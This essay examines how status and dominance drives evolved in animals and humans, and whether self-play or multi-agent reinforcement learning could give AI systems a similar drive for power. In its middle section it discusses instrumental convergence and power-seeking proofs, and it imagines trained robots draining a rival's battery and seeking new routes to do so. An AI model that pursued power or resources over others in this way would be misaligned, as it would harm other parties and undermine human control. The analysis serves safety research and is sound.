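# Status and dominance drives: their evolution in social groups and whether competitive AI training could produce them

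## The question and the ideas it rests on

Status and dominance drives are motives to rise in a group's ranking and to hold power over its other members. On the usual evolutionary account, humans have them because their ancestors competed with one another. Individuals who outranked their neighbours got more food, mates and protection, so they left more children, who inherited some of the traits that made their parents care about rank.

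Some AI systems also acquire their skills by competing with one another. A program that learns Go by playing copies of itself faces opponents that improve as it does, and its best strategy depends on how they play. Could such training make an AI system want power, much as evolution made people want it? Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, have argued that AI lacks a drive to dominate because it did not evolve. Whether their argument holds for systems trained by competition depends on which features of evolution produced the drive and whether competitive training shares them.

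### Rank by force and rank by esteem

Status is an individual's standing in a group. It shows in who gives way to whom, and in who gets food or mates when they are scarce. Research on status in animals dates back about a century to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's description of a "pecking order" among chickens, a ranking of birds by their influence over their flock-mates (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022, *The centennial of the pecking order*).

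Humans hold rank in two ways, through dominance and through prestige. Dominance is rank gained by force or threat, where others yield to avoid the consequences of resisting. Prestige is rank that others freely grant to someone whose skill or knowledge benefits them. The distinction comes from Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White. According to *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, they argued that dominance is common across social species while prestige is unique to humans, because humans depend so heavily on learning from each other.

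In a garage with one good repair bay, the same mechanic always gets it because he shouts at anyone else who parks there and has twice thrown somebody's tools into the yard. His standing lasts as long as the others fear him. In the garage across the road, the good bay goes to a mechanic whom the others want close by because she can hear what is wrong with an engine. She keeps her standing as long as she is worth learning from. If two of the juniors in the first garage agree to face the mechanic down together, they form a coalition, which is two or more individuals acting together against others in a conflict. Coalitions make rank depend less on individual strength, since two weak individuals can often beat a strong one.

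Prestige can produce steep inequality without threats. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) put 800 people into groups of ten, with no way to punish each other, and had them judge whether a field of dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow. In the last 40 of 50 rounds, each participant also chose a group member to copy and earned a bonus that depended partly on that person's accuracy. A table showed each member's prestige, measured by how often others had copied them, and their accuracy on between one and ten recent rounds. Participants gave prestige about 3.4 times the weight of accuracy when the table showed accuracy for one round, and 0.4 times the weight when it showed ten. Influence was concentrated in a few people in both cases. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 when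 one person has all the influence, averaged 0.47.

### When success depends on what others do

The fitness of many traits (roughly, how many offspring their bearers leave) depends on how common those traits and their rivals are in the population. This is called frequency-dependent selection. Thick fur, by contrast, helps an animal in the cold whether or not its neighbours have it.

*Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) illustrates negative frequency dependence, in which a trait loses value as it spreads, with a simple case, the small marine crustacean *Paracerceis sculpta*. Females gather inside sponges, and one kind of male competes to keep each gathering to himself. Two other kinds get in without a contest, one by looking like a female and the other by being small. These tactics work well while few males use them, but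 their average success falls as they become more common. Over a lifetime, the three kinds of male do equally well. Negative frequency dependence also applies in the hawk-dove game, the standard model of animal fights.

Positive frequency dependence favours traits that are already common. Predators learn to avoid the warning colours they meet most often, so a *Heliconius* butterfly is safest with the local pattern, and the most common pattern takes over. Svensson (2017) gives this example in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* and notes that other researchers have proposed similar self-reinforcing feedback in the formation of human coalitions.

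Selection of this kind need not leave anyone better off. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, trace this point to the geneticist Sewall Wright and give a small model of it. To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose type B always leaves 8 offspring and type A leaves $10-4p$, where $p$ is the share of A in the population. When A is rare, it leaves nearly 10, so it spreads until $p=0.5$, where both types leave 8. The population average is $8+2p-4p^2$, which peaks at 8.25 when A makes up a quarter of the population. As A's share grows from a quarter to a half, selection still favours A, but the average falls back to 8, the same as before A appeared.

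What carried A forward was its relative payoff, an individual's payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. The half-and-half mix is also an example of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. (A population of pure B is open to A, and a population of pure A, whose members leave only 6 offspring each, is open to B.)

Social selection is selection that comes from the behaviour and choices of other members of the species. Falk and colleagues contrast it with ecological selection, which comes from climate, predators and the difficulty of catching prey. Competition for mates is one form of social selection, and competition over food is another. For example, some female white-necked jacobins, a species of hummingbird, look like males, which are more aggressive. Other birds attack these females less, so they get more nectar. *Social competition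 and selection in males and females* lists four forms of competition common among vertebrates: competitive displays, fighting, competition for rank, and suppressing the reproduction of rivals.

How much strength or how many allies an animal needs depends on its rivals, which are evolving too. That makes it much harder to say when an animal has enough of either than when a winter coat is thick enough. Such a contest can still settle into a balance, as the isopods show, so escalation need not be endless. But an animal that stopped caring about rank at some fixed level would be at a disadvantage whenever its rivals kept caring.

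### Learning from reward, alone and against rivals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It often starts random, and a learning algorithm then adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise reward over time, not just at the next step (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*). The usual measure is $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In chess the only reward may come at the end (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and much of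 the difficulty is working out which moves contributed to the result.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents into one environment, where each one's reward depends on the others' actions as well as its own. Unlike a maze, a rival that learns can change while an agent is learning to beat it. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best policy is to always play paper. If the opponent switches to scissors, that policy goes from winning every round to losing every round, although the rules and rewards haven't changed. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. It resembles frequency dependence, since the value of paper depends on how much rock there is.

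Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. With two players, someone who simply wanted to win would therefore make the same moves as someone motivated by spite, the desire to frustrate what others want even when doing so harms oneself. An observer could not tell from their moves which motive each player had.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, learned this way without any records of human play. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The older opponents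 guard against "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns a narrow way of beating its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against others. Population-based training is closer to breeding. Many agents train at once, and the training program copies the better ones with small changes and drops the worse ones.

### A habit, a means and a drive

In all these methods, the learning algorithm uses reward to change the policy. That leaves open what goals, if any, the finished agent has.

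In a hypothetical simulated town, two delivery robots each earn a point for every parcel they deliver. Driving uses up charge, and each robot can drain the other's battery into its own. After long training, one of them drains its rival at every chance. Observers could fairly say it has a disposition to take, where a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, whatever the cause. The designers then give both robots batteries that never run down, so draining the rival wastes time and gains the robot nothing, either immediately or later. What the robot does next depends on why it drained its rival before. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the general point that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on the motive behind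 it.

The taking may have been a habit that worked in one game. Draining a nearby rival led to more points, so seeing a nearby rival now triggers the behaviour. This robot keeps draining rivals after the change, and if training has ended it may continue indefinitely, since nothing updates its policy any more. But it does so only when the trigger is present, so it stops if the rival is behind a door that the robot has never had to open.

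By contrast, a robot that took battery charge as a means to deliver parcels would leave its rival alone and get on with the parcels once it could tell that extra charge was useless. It would start taking more again if charge became scarce.

The idea that power is useful in this way for almost any goal is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with both curing diseases and winning at Dota, so agents with very different final goals might all pursue them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this idea, showing that optimal policies tend to seek power over the environment when it has certain symmetries. The proof does not assume a human-like instinct for power, but it concerns policies that are already optimal and does not by itself establish what a given training process will produce.

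Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts how much it predicts, since we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

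A drive is a motive to get something for its own sake. A robot with a drive for power over its rival would keep draining the rival after the change, even if that meant delivering fewer parcels. If the closed door kept it out, it would look for another way in, and if it found none, it might block the only road the rival could use. A drive differs from a habit in this readiness to find new routes, and human status-seeking has it. The Alignment Forum post mentions that status-seekers chase prestigious titles and social media followings, and social media did not exist when our ancestors lived on the savannah.

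Alex Turner, who led the 2021 work on optimal policies and writes online as TurnTrout, has argued in the essay *Intrinsic power-seeking* that AI training might produce such a drive even without competition. He reasons that people will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and that because many tasks involve gaining power, training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. He thinks there is a decent chance that the reinforced circuits will favour power for the AI itself and not just for the user. A commenter on the essay saw no difference between this and an ordinary instrumental motive, arguing that muscles also "intrinsically" fire when told to, yet their firing serves some further end. Turner replied that the circuits he has in mind make the agent seek power without serving any broader plan.

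The commenter is right that the two look the same as long as power is useful. Cases like the robots' new batteries can distinguish them, but the test needs careful design. An agent that hoards resources with no use in mind may only be prudent, like people who buy insurance, so the resources have to be useless both now and later, and the agent has to know this. It also doesn't prove much if the hoarding fades under further training, because a drive that reduces reward could fade too.

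An experiment that Thorstad cites shows how hard it can be to infer a goal from behaviour. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, then placed it in surroundings with plenty of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad describes the agent as having developed a goal of collecting keys, which would mean that a means had become an end. But the behaviour also fits a policy that had learned to move towards any keys in sight. One could test between these explanations by putting a key where the agent could reach it only by doing something it had never done before.

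## Why the payoff of aggression depends on what others do

Animals often show restraint when fighting rivals of their own species. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes his flank. Biologists used to explain this restraint as a way to protect the species from injuries among its members, but that explanation relies on selection between whole groups, which works only in rather special circumstances. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal, and introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy.

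A simulation compared five strategies in contests where winning earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100. "Hawk" always fights dangerously. "Mouse" never does, and flees when attacked. Hawks averaged 80 points against mice but −19.5 against each other, while a mouse facing a hawk averaged 19.5 because it escaped unhurt and saved time. Mice could therefore spread in a population of hawks. No other strategy did better in a population of "Retaliators", which fight harmlessly unless the opponent turns dangerous. Other researchers soon questioned the numbers behind this result, according to Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, but the method of asking which behavior pays when everyone else is doing it has lasted.

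### The hawk-dove game

The best-known model of this kind, the hawk-dove game, is simpler, with only two strategies. As Leimar and McNamara point out, the game isn't in the 1973 paper, though people often credit it to that paper. The derivation here follows Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976).

Two equally strong animals compete for a prize worth $V$ offspring. A hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats, and an injury means $C$ fewer offspring. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates.

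| Average payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| a dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

When two hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of gaining $V$ or losing $C$. When two doves meet, each also has an even chance of gaining $V$, but they settle the contest without injury.

Let $p$ be the share of hawks in the population. If animals meet at random, a hawk earns $p(V-C)/2+(1-p)V$ on average and a dove earns $(1-p)V/2$. Whichever type earns more will spread, so the mixture can only settle where the two are equal:

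$p(V-C)/2+(1-p)V=(1-p)V/2$

Moving everything to the left and doubling it gives $V-pC=0$, so $p=V/C$. This works only if $V$ is less than $C$. If the value of the prize is greater than the harm from an injury, hawks do better than doves in any mixture and take over completely.

Take $V=2$ and $C=6$. A hawk then gets −2 against another hawk and 2 against a dove, and a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove. The stable share of hawks is a third. At that point a dove earns $\frac{2}{3}\times 1$, or 0.67, and a hawk earns $\frac{1}{3}\times(-2)+\frac{2}{3}\times 2$, which is also 0.67. If hawks are rarer, say a tenth of the population, they earn 1.6 to the doves' 0.9 and become more common. If they make up half, they earn nothing while doves earn 0.5, and their numbers fall. (The mixture could equally consist of identical animals that each escalate in a third of their contests.)

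In an all-dove population, everyone would earn 1. Selection instead leads to a level of fighting that leaves the average animal with a third less. At that level, doves and hawks earn the same, so an individual gains nothing by being peaceful. A population of doves would not last, because the first hawk in it would earn 2. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, remarks that whether such models predict restraint depends on what one expected beforehand. Animals in these models don't fight as hard as possible every time, but they fight much more than would be good for the population.

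At the stable mixture, more dangerous weapons leave animals better off on average, because fewer are willing to risk a fight. One animal always gets the prize, so the average payoff is $V/2$ minus the average loss from injuries, which is $p^2C/2$ per animal. At the stable share of hawks, this loss equals $V^2/2C$, which shrinks as $C$ grows. Doubling $C$ to 12, for example, reduces the share of hawks to a sixth and raises the average payoff from 0.67 to 0.83.

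Competition alone doesn't favour unlimited aggression. How much it favours depends on the size of the prize relative to what a loser stands to lose, which for an animal includes its future chances to breed. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony and a queen that withdrew would have no other chance to breed. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously, and their injuries are more severe in species where fewer females emerge in a fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that restraint depends more on an animal's prospects beyond the current fight than on the threat of retaliation, which was Maynard Smith and Price's original explanation.

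Evidence for stable mixtures in nature is harder to get, because researchers have to show that the different strategies do equally well. Maynard Smith and Parker had one good case, though it involved searching for mates, not fighting. Male dung flies wait for females at cowpats. Fresh pats attract more females, but a male who stays after the others have left has the latecomers to himself. Males who left early and males who left late had about the same mating success.

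### Settling a contest without a fight

The animals in the basic game have no way to tell each other apart. If one of them got to the prize first and both know it, they can follow a strategy that Maynard Smith and Parker called "Bourgeois", which is to escalate as the owner and retreat as the intruder. Two animals following this rule never fight. If each is the owner half the time, then with $V=2$ and $C=6$ each averages 1, the same as in a population of doves. Unlike a population of doves, this one is stable, because newcomers playing hawk or dove do worse. A hawk wins 2 when it meets an intruder but averages −2 against owners, for an overall average of 0, while a dove averages 0.5.

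The rule can work even if being the owner doesn't make an animal any stronger. It holds because everyone else follows it, like the rule of driving on the left. The reverse rule, under which owners always give way, is also stable in the model. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that such "paradoxical" rules occur in nature. They showed, for one kind of contest, that if owners have more to gain, a population that starts out ignoring ownership can evolve the rule that favors owners but not the reverse one.

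Observations of butterflies and baboons fit this idea. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves when the resident challenges him. One researcher let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping the other in darkness. After two weeks, he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest, as expected if each took himself for the owner. In an experiment with hamadryas baboons, a male who had watched another male spend 15 minutes with a new female did not try to take her. When the roles were reversed with a different female, the other male held back.

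The best-known test has held up less well. Speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In a field experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to move in, and released the first. The new owner won every time. But later observers found that a returning owner typically took his patch back, and another experiment showed that males persisted longer where they had recently met females. Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win because they are better fighters or value the place more, which would make ownership a sign of those advantages rather than a pure convention.

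Grafen raised a more general objection. If territories last a long time, vacancies are rare, and only owners breed, an intruder who respects ownership will probably never breed. It has almost nothing to lose by fighting, so it should fight even against poor odds. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It undermines any rule that permanently makes the same individuals lose, including one based on adult size. A rule based on age avoids this problem because the young who give way now will be old later. Conventions can therefore settle disputes over a patch of sunlight or a single mating, but an animal has little reason to respect them when all its future breeding depends on the outcome.

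Differences in size and strength can also settle contests if the animals can detect them. When a Dall ram joins a new group, his place depends partly on the size of his horns, and only rams of about equal size fight. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish uncertainty about which animal is larger from uncertainty about whether the larger one would win. If both rams can see whose horns are larger, the difference can settle the contest even when horn size is a poor guide to who would win. But if they can't judge the difference reliably, both may think they are larger, and then they fight.

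Animals can also learn about each other during a contest. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a butting match in rounds. The prize is worth 10, and the penalty for losing a round doubles each round, from 1 in the first to 16 in the fifth. When the stronger ram is certain to win each round, a ram that loses once knows it is weaker, and the stable strategy is to leave at once. When the stronger ram wins 70% of rounds, a ram does best to hold out until it loses the third round. When the rams are equally strong, the result is a mixture in which 28% give up after losing the first round and 72% carry on to the fourth.

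Later models treat a contest as repeated sampling with error, much as a statistician estimates an average. One of these models matched the fights of a cichlid fish fairly well. The fish begin with displays that take little effort and reveal little. Only closely matched fish move on to more demanding behaviour, which reveals more. Researchers still disagree about whether animals in most species compare themselves with their opponent or mainly track their own condition.

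### From contests to a rank order

The contests discussed so far were isolated, but animals in a group meet the same opponents repeatedly. Maynard Smith and Parker warned that their theory did not cover repeated contests, because an animal's behaviour then probably depends on its history with that opponent. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) defines a dominance hierarchy as the set of dominance relations across all pairs in a group.

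A hierarchy is linear if each animal dominates every animal ranked below it. It is not linear if it contains a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. Linear hierarchies are common in groups of up to about ten, and chance does not explain them. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) gives the probability that a group of $n$ would be linear if a coin toss decided which animal dominated in each pair: $n!/2^{n(n-1)/2}$. That is 37.5% for four animals and about one in 6,700 for eight.

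A ranking may simply reflect differences in strength between animals. It may also arise because the result of one contest affects later ones. With winner and loser effects, an animal that has won becomes more likely to win its next contest, even against a new opponent, and one that has lost becomes more likely to lose again. There are also bystander effects, where animals that watch a contest change how they treat the contestants.

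Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, show how ranks can arise among animals that start out identical. Winning a fight multiplies an animal's fighting-ability score by one factor, and losing multiplies it by another. Each animal's chance of winning is its share of the two opponents' combined score. For illustration, if the factors were 1.1 and 0.9, the winner of a first fight between two equals would have a 55% chance of winning a rematch. An animal fights only if the ratio of its score to its opponent's is above a threshold, which evolves. In each scenario, Kura and colleagues found a single best threshold, whereas the basic hawk-dove game often gives a mixture of strategies. At that threshold, the hierarchy formed quickly, and from then on at least one animal in every pair was unwilling to fight.

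How linear the ranks become depends on how animals respond to past fights and what they know about their opponents. Kura and colleagues summarise earlier models by Lee Dugatkin, who simulated groups of four animals. With only a winner effect, a linear hierarchy emerged. With only a loser effect, one animal came out on top, but the order of the rest was unclear. With both effects, the top rank was clear, and sometimes the second was too. In these simulations, the animals knew only their own record. When Dugatkin let them estimate an opponent's ability, even inaccurately, the hierarchies became linear.

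An animal's strength and its record of wins and losses evidently do not fully explain its rank in a group. Chase and Lindquist describe an experiment in which cichlid fish met either in isolated pairs or in groups of four, then met again after two weeks apart, which is long enough for them to forget each other. The same fish dominated both times in 94% of isolated pairs but in only 75% of pairs within groups, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time. The loser effect was also weaker in groups. Fish that had lost before lost again 87% of the time in isolated pairs but 59% of the time in groups, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

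Chase and Lindquist propose studying dominance in sets of three animals instead of in individuals. About half of the 14 groups of hens they discuss had a non-linear hierarchy at some point in 12 hours. But cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, became linear much faster than linear orders became cycles, and a simulation that included this difference reproduced the hens' mostly linear ranks. The simulation describes the pattern well but doesn't explain why hens break cycles. Their earlier study suggested that hens keep track of who dominates whom and work to make the order consistent.

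A simpler explanation may be enough. In *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) simulated agents that move around, stay near the group and attack anyone who comes too close. Losers flee and end up at the edge, so agents mostly meet others of similar rank, and low-ranking agents rarely defeat high-ranking ones. The simulation reproduced many features of the hens' hierarchies, and removing either the winner-loser effect or the spatial positions made the match markedly worse. The match in linearity is weak evidence, because the researchers raised the intensity of aggression until the linearity matched that of the hens. The other similarities, such as long runs of attacks by one bird on another, are stronger evidence.

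An audience also changes the payoffs. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) adds eavesdroppers to the hawk-dove game. Eavesdroppers yield to opponents that won their last contest and fight those that lost. Although they avoid the most aggressive opponents, their presence generally increases fighting, because winning now brings easier contests later as well as the same prize as before.

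### Larger groups, and the value of giving way

The basic game has only two players. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) extends it to groups of $N$ animals competing for one prize, $V$. If there are no hawks, the doves share the prize and get $V/N$ each. If there are any, the doves get nothing and the $h$ hawks fight among themselves, averaging $(V-(h-1)C)/h$ each. Doves can survive whenever the loss from injury, $C$, is greater than $V/(N-1)$. If the prize is 2, $C$ must be above 2 in pairs but only above 0.5 in groups of five, because a hawk in a larger group is more likely to meet other hawks.

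With $V=2$ and $C=6$ as before, the stable share of hawks in groups of five is about an eighth, down from a third in pairs. Yet the average animal loses more relative to an all-dove population. It earns 0.23 instead of 0.40, a loss of about 41%, compared with 33% in pairs. Although hawks are rare, nearly half of all groups contain at least one, and a single hawk leaves every dove in its group with nothing.

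Chen and colleagues then let doves join together to drive off hawks, at some cost to themselves, if the group has enough doves. Depending on the costs and the number required, doves may take over completely, or the population may end up all dove or all hawk depending on how many doves it started with. This is positive frequency dependence, because defending the prize benefits a dove only where others will join in.

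These groups still have no ranks, because the animals do not remember one another. Once they do, neither hawk nor dove is a good strategy. Suppose five animals have a known order and the higher-ranked animal always wins a fight. The third-ranked animal meets each of the others once over a prize worth 2, and losing a fight causes injuries that subtract 6. If it stands firm against the two below it and yields to the two above, it gains 4. If it stands firm against all four, it still gains 4 from those below but loses 12 to those above, for a total of −8. If it yields to all four, it gains at most 2, and less once the others notice. This animal therefore loses more by failing to submit than by failing to fight.

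Selection should therefore favour animals that can tell how they compare with others. How readily low-ranked animals accept their place depends on what low rank offers them, as the desperado effect implies. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) reports simulations in which strong loser effects, which take an animal out of the competition, evolved more readily when low-ranked animals could still breed. Animals can also gain rank by waiting, because if the top animal dies, everyone below moves up a place without a fight. *The dynamics of dominance* (Strauss and Shizuka, 2022) cites theoretical work suggesting that selection for status-seeking is weaker where subordinates can reach high rank by queuing. Where they have to displace another animal, they may do better to put resources into growth early. Winning rank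 can set an animal back, so it may have to hold that rank for some time before it benefits overall.

Most of these models leave out lasting alliances. Chase and Lindquist exclude elephants, hyenas and dolphins from their account because these animals form such alliances. A female spotted hyena's rank largely follows her mother's, but Strauss and Shizuka report that females overtake higher-ranked females with the support of allies.

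The models also leave out what an animal wants. Kura and colleagues' animals follow a threshold, and van Haeringen and Hemelrijk's agents each have a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. They form a hierarchy without any concept of rank or desire to raise their own. An orderly hierarchy is therefore not in itself evidence that any of its members has a drive for rank.

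## Evolutionary accounts of human status-seeking and coalitions

People seem to want rank, unlike the animals in those models. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland reviewed research from many fields for *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) and concluded that the desire is fundamental. People's self-esteem, well-being and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. They prefer settings that offer them more status and react strongly when something threatens it. The pattern held across cultures, ages, personalities and both sexes, and did not look like a by-product of wanting to belong.

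The review defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and treats power as separate. It is therefore good evidence that people want others to think well of them, but much weaker evidence that they want to control others. It also leaves open whether people are born wanting respect or learn to want it because it brings them other things.

Evolutionary explanations of the desire differ over what kind of competition produced it, and they predict somewhat different desires.

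### Dominance inherited from apes

Chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives, have dominance hierarchies in which high rank brings food and matings. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue that because humans share an ancestor with these apes, we should assume by default that humans inherited some of the same psychology. If so, signs of it should appear early in life, in many cultures, and in forms that resemble those seen in apes.

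Much of the evidence reviewed fits an evolutionary account. Infants of six to ten months expect a larger or stronger individual to get its way. Before their first birthday, they also seem to understand that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Children as young as two form linear hierarchies in groups. Physical aggression peaks at age two or three and declines from four or five, as children adopt adult rules about fairness. The human display of pride has a counterpart in the chimpanzee's bluff display, and the lowered posture of shame resembles the crouch of a submissive primate.

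The infant studies show that humans can read rank very early, but an infant can expect the bigger individual to win without wanting to be the bigger one. Toddlers' fights are more relevant to whether children want rank, though a child who shoves another to get a toy may only want the toy. In a German study that Zeng and colleagues describe, children aged 8 to 11 played in pairs with one attractive toy. Some got more time with it by helping and giving advice, and others got just as much by pushing, grabbing and insulting. The children had a reason to use either tactic even if they didn't care about rank, because both got them more time with the toy.

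### Prestige as payment for knowledge

Henrich and Gil-White propose a different origin in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Humans depend on skills they learn from others, so selection favoured people who could tell who was successful and copy them. Copying works better at close range and over a long time, but a skilled hunter has no obvious reason to put up with a crowd of learners. Learners therefore evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to the people they wanted to learn from. Once many people did this, newcomers could choose whom to copy by looking at who already received deference, instead of judging skill themselves.

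This account predicts that people will seek out the prestigious and avoid the dominant. Children learn to tell the two apart. In a study of British and Chinese children that Zeng and colleagues cite, five-year-olds associated prestige with being liked and dominance with being feared. They occasionally mixed the two up, but by age ten children almost never did.

The theory mainly explains why people follow others. It explains the wish to be followed only indirectly. Once learners defer to people in exchange for the chance to learn from them, people benefit from being worth learning from, or from appearing to be. A person with this wish would care about an audience's opinion and would gain nothing from frightening it.

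Morgan, Watson and colleagues tested the last step of the theory in their dots experiment, in which people tended to copy those whom others had copied. According to Arizona State University's press release about the study, *From leadership to influencers* (February 2026), in many groups one or two people were shaping most decisions within minutes. The researchers also ran evolutionary simulations, in which natural selection favoured this tendency to follow prestige. Both results support the theory. Morgan thinks that inequality of influence may go back deep into prehistory, contrary to the older view that early hunter-gatherers were mostly equal, but an experiment on living volunteers can't show when the tendency evolved.

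### Competition that feeds on itself

The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature". As our ancestors got better at dealing with predators and competing species, other people became the main obstacle to an individual's reproductive success. Cleverer rivals made cleverness more valuable, which produced cleverer rivals in the next generation. Alexander drew on Mary Jane West-Eberhard's work on social selection. *Sexual selection is a form of social selection* explains that she treated competition for mates as one case of a wider process, which can also favour costly ornaments and weapons in non-sexual contests.

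Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, extend Alexander's model and distinguish two mechanisms. One is an arms race, in which each improvement by one competitor selects for improvement in others. The other is choice of partners or traits, so that if people prefer generous partners, generosity spreads, and the preference can spread with it because the two become genetically associated. They suggest that such feedback can occur in rivalry within groups, the choice of allies and mates, infants' appeals to caregivers, cultural learning and competition between groups.

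The model most directly predicts social skill, such as reading intentions, recruiting allies and managing a reputation. A desire for rank would fit, but so would loyalty and honesty, which Crespi and colleagues expect partner choice to favour. They also argue that mental arms races, unlike those over antlers, have no natural limit, because the organisation of a brain can keep getting more complex, like software. That seems too strong, because complex skills take time to learn and, as they accept, the energy demands of neural tissue may limit brain size.

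The evidence for Alexander's model is thin. Fossils show that human ancestors walked upright more than two million years before their brains changed much, and used tools at least a million years before their brains grew. This timing is a problem for Darwin's suggestion that tool use and intelligence drove each other, but it doesn't establish that social competition drove brain growth instead. Crespi and colleagues consider the long history of warfare perhaps the most telling support for Alexander, but almost any theory of human nature has to account for warfare. They acknowledge critics' objection that the model lacks concrete empirical support for its specific processes. They say it would be refuted by solid findings that these processes do not occur in human societies or make no difference to people's genetic success.

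### Coalitions that restrain the strong

Apes form coalitions too, but mostly to keep or change their place in the hierarchy. Many human foraging groups have had no bosses. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explained this as "reverse dominance". In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, he argued that these groups appear to lack a hierarchy because followers dominate their leaders, and that this became possible only once humans could punish people deliberately and on moral grounds.

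Zeng and colleagues describe how such groups respond to someone who tries to dominate them. Giving orders or taking too much of the meat can be enough to draw criticism and ridicule, and the response may escalate to ostracism or execution. Language made it easier to plan an ambush, and projectile weapons made it less risky to carry one out. People could also leave, because marriage and gift exchange gave them ties to other bands.

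*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) presents a model in which equality arises among competitors who aren't aiming for it. Members of a group differ greatly in fighting ability, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each also has an "affinity" for every other member, which starts at zero. Pairs come into conflict at random, and every other member has an even chance of noticing. A bystander who notices picks one of the two fighters at random and either helps that fighter or goes on to consider the other. The chance of helping someone is 5% when affinity is zero and rises with affinity.

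The fight may now have several people on each side. A side with $n$ members of average ability $\bar{s}$ has strength $S=\bar{s}n^2$, and it beats a side of strength $S'$ with probability $S/(S+S')$. Because $n$ is squared, the number of members matters more than their average ability. A man of ability 4 fighting alone beats a man of ability 10 only 29% of the time (4/14). With one helper of ability 4 he wins 62% of the time (16/26), and with two he wins 78% (36/46).

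After a fight, affinity rises by 1 between winners and by 0.5 between losers, and falls by 0.5 between opponents. All affinities fade towards zero over time. A bystander who happens to help the winner becomes more likely to help that person again, which makes both more likely to win, even though nobody works out whether joining a fight will benefit them.

Whether lasting alliances form depends on how quickly affinities are reinforced and how quickly they fade. At the starting settings, each bystander has about a 5% chance of joining a given fight, so an average fight attracts 0.4 helpers in a group of ten and 0.9 in a group of twenty. In small or inattentive groups, affinities fade before anything renews them. As group size, awareness or memory increases, the model shifts abruptly from no alliances to at least one whose members always support each other. A member's success then depends mainly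 on the alliance and only weakly on personal strength. Group-wide inequality need not fall, because one alliance can do far better than another.

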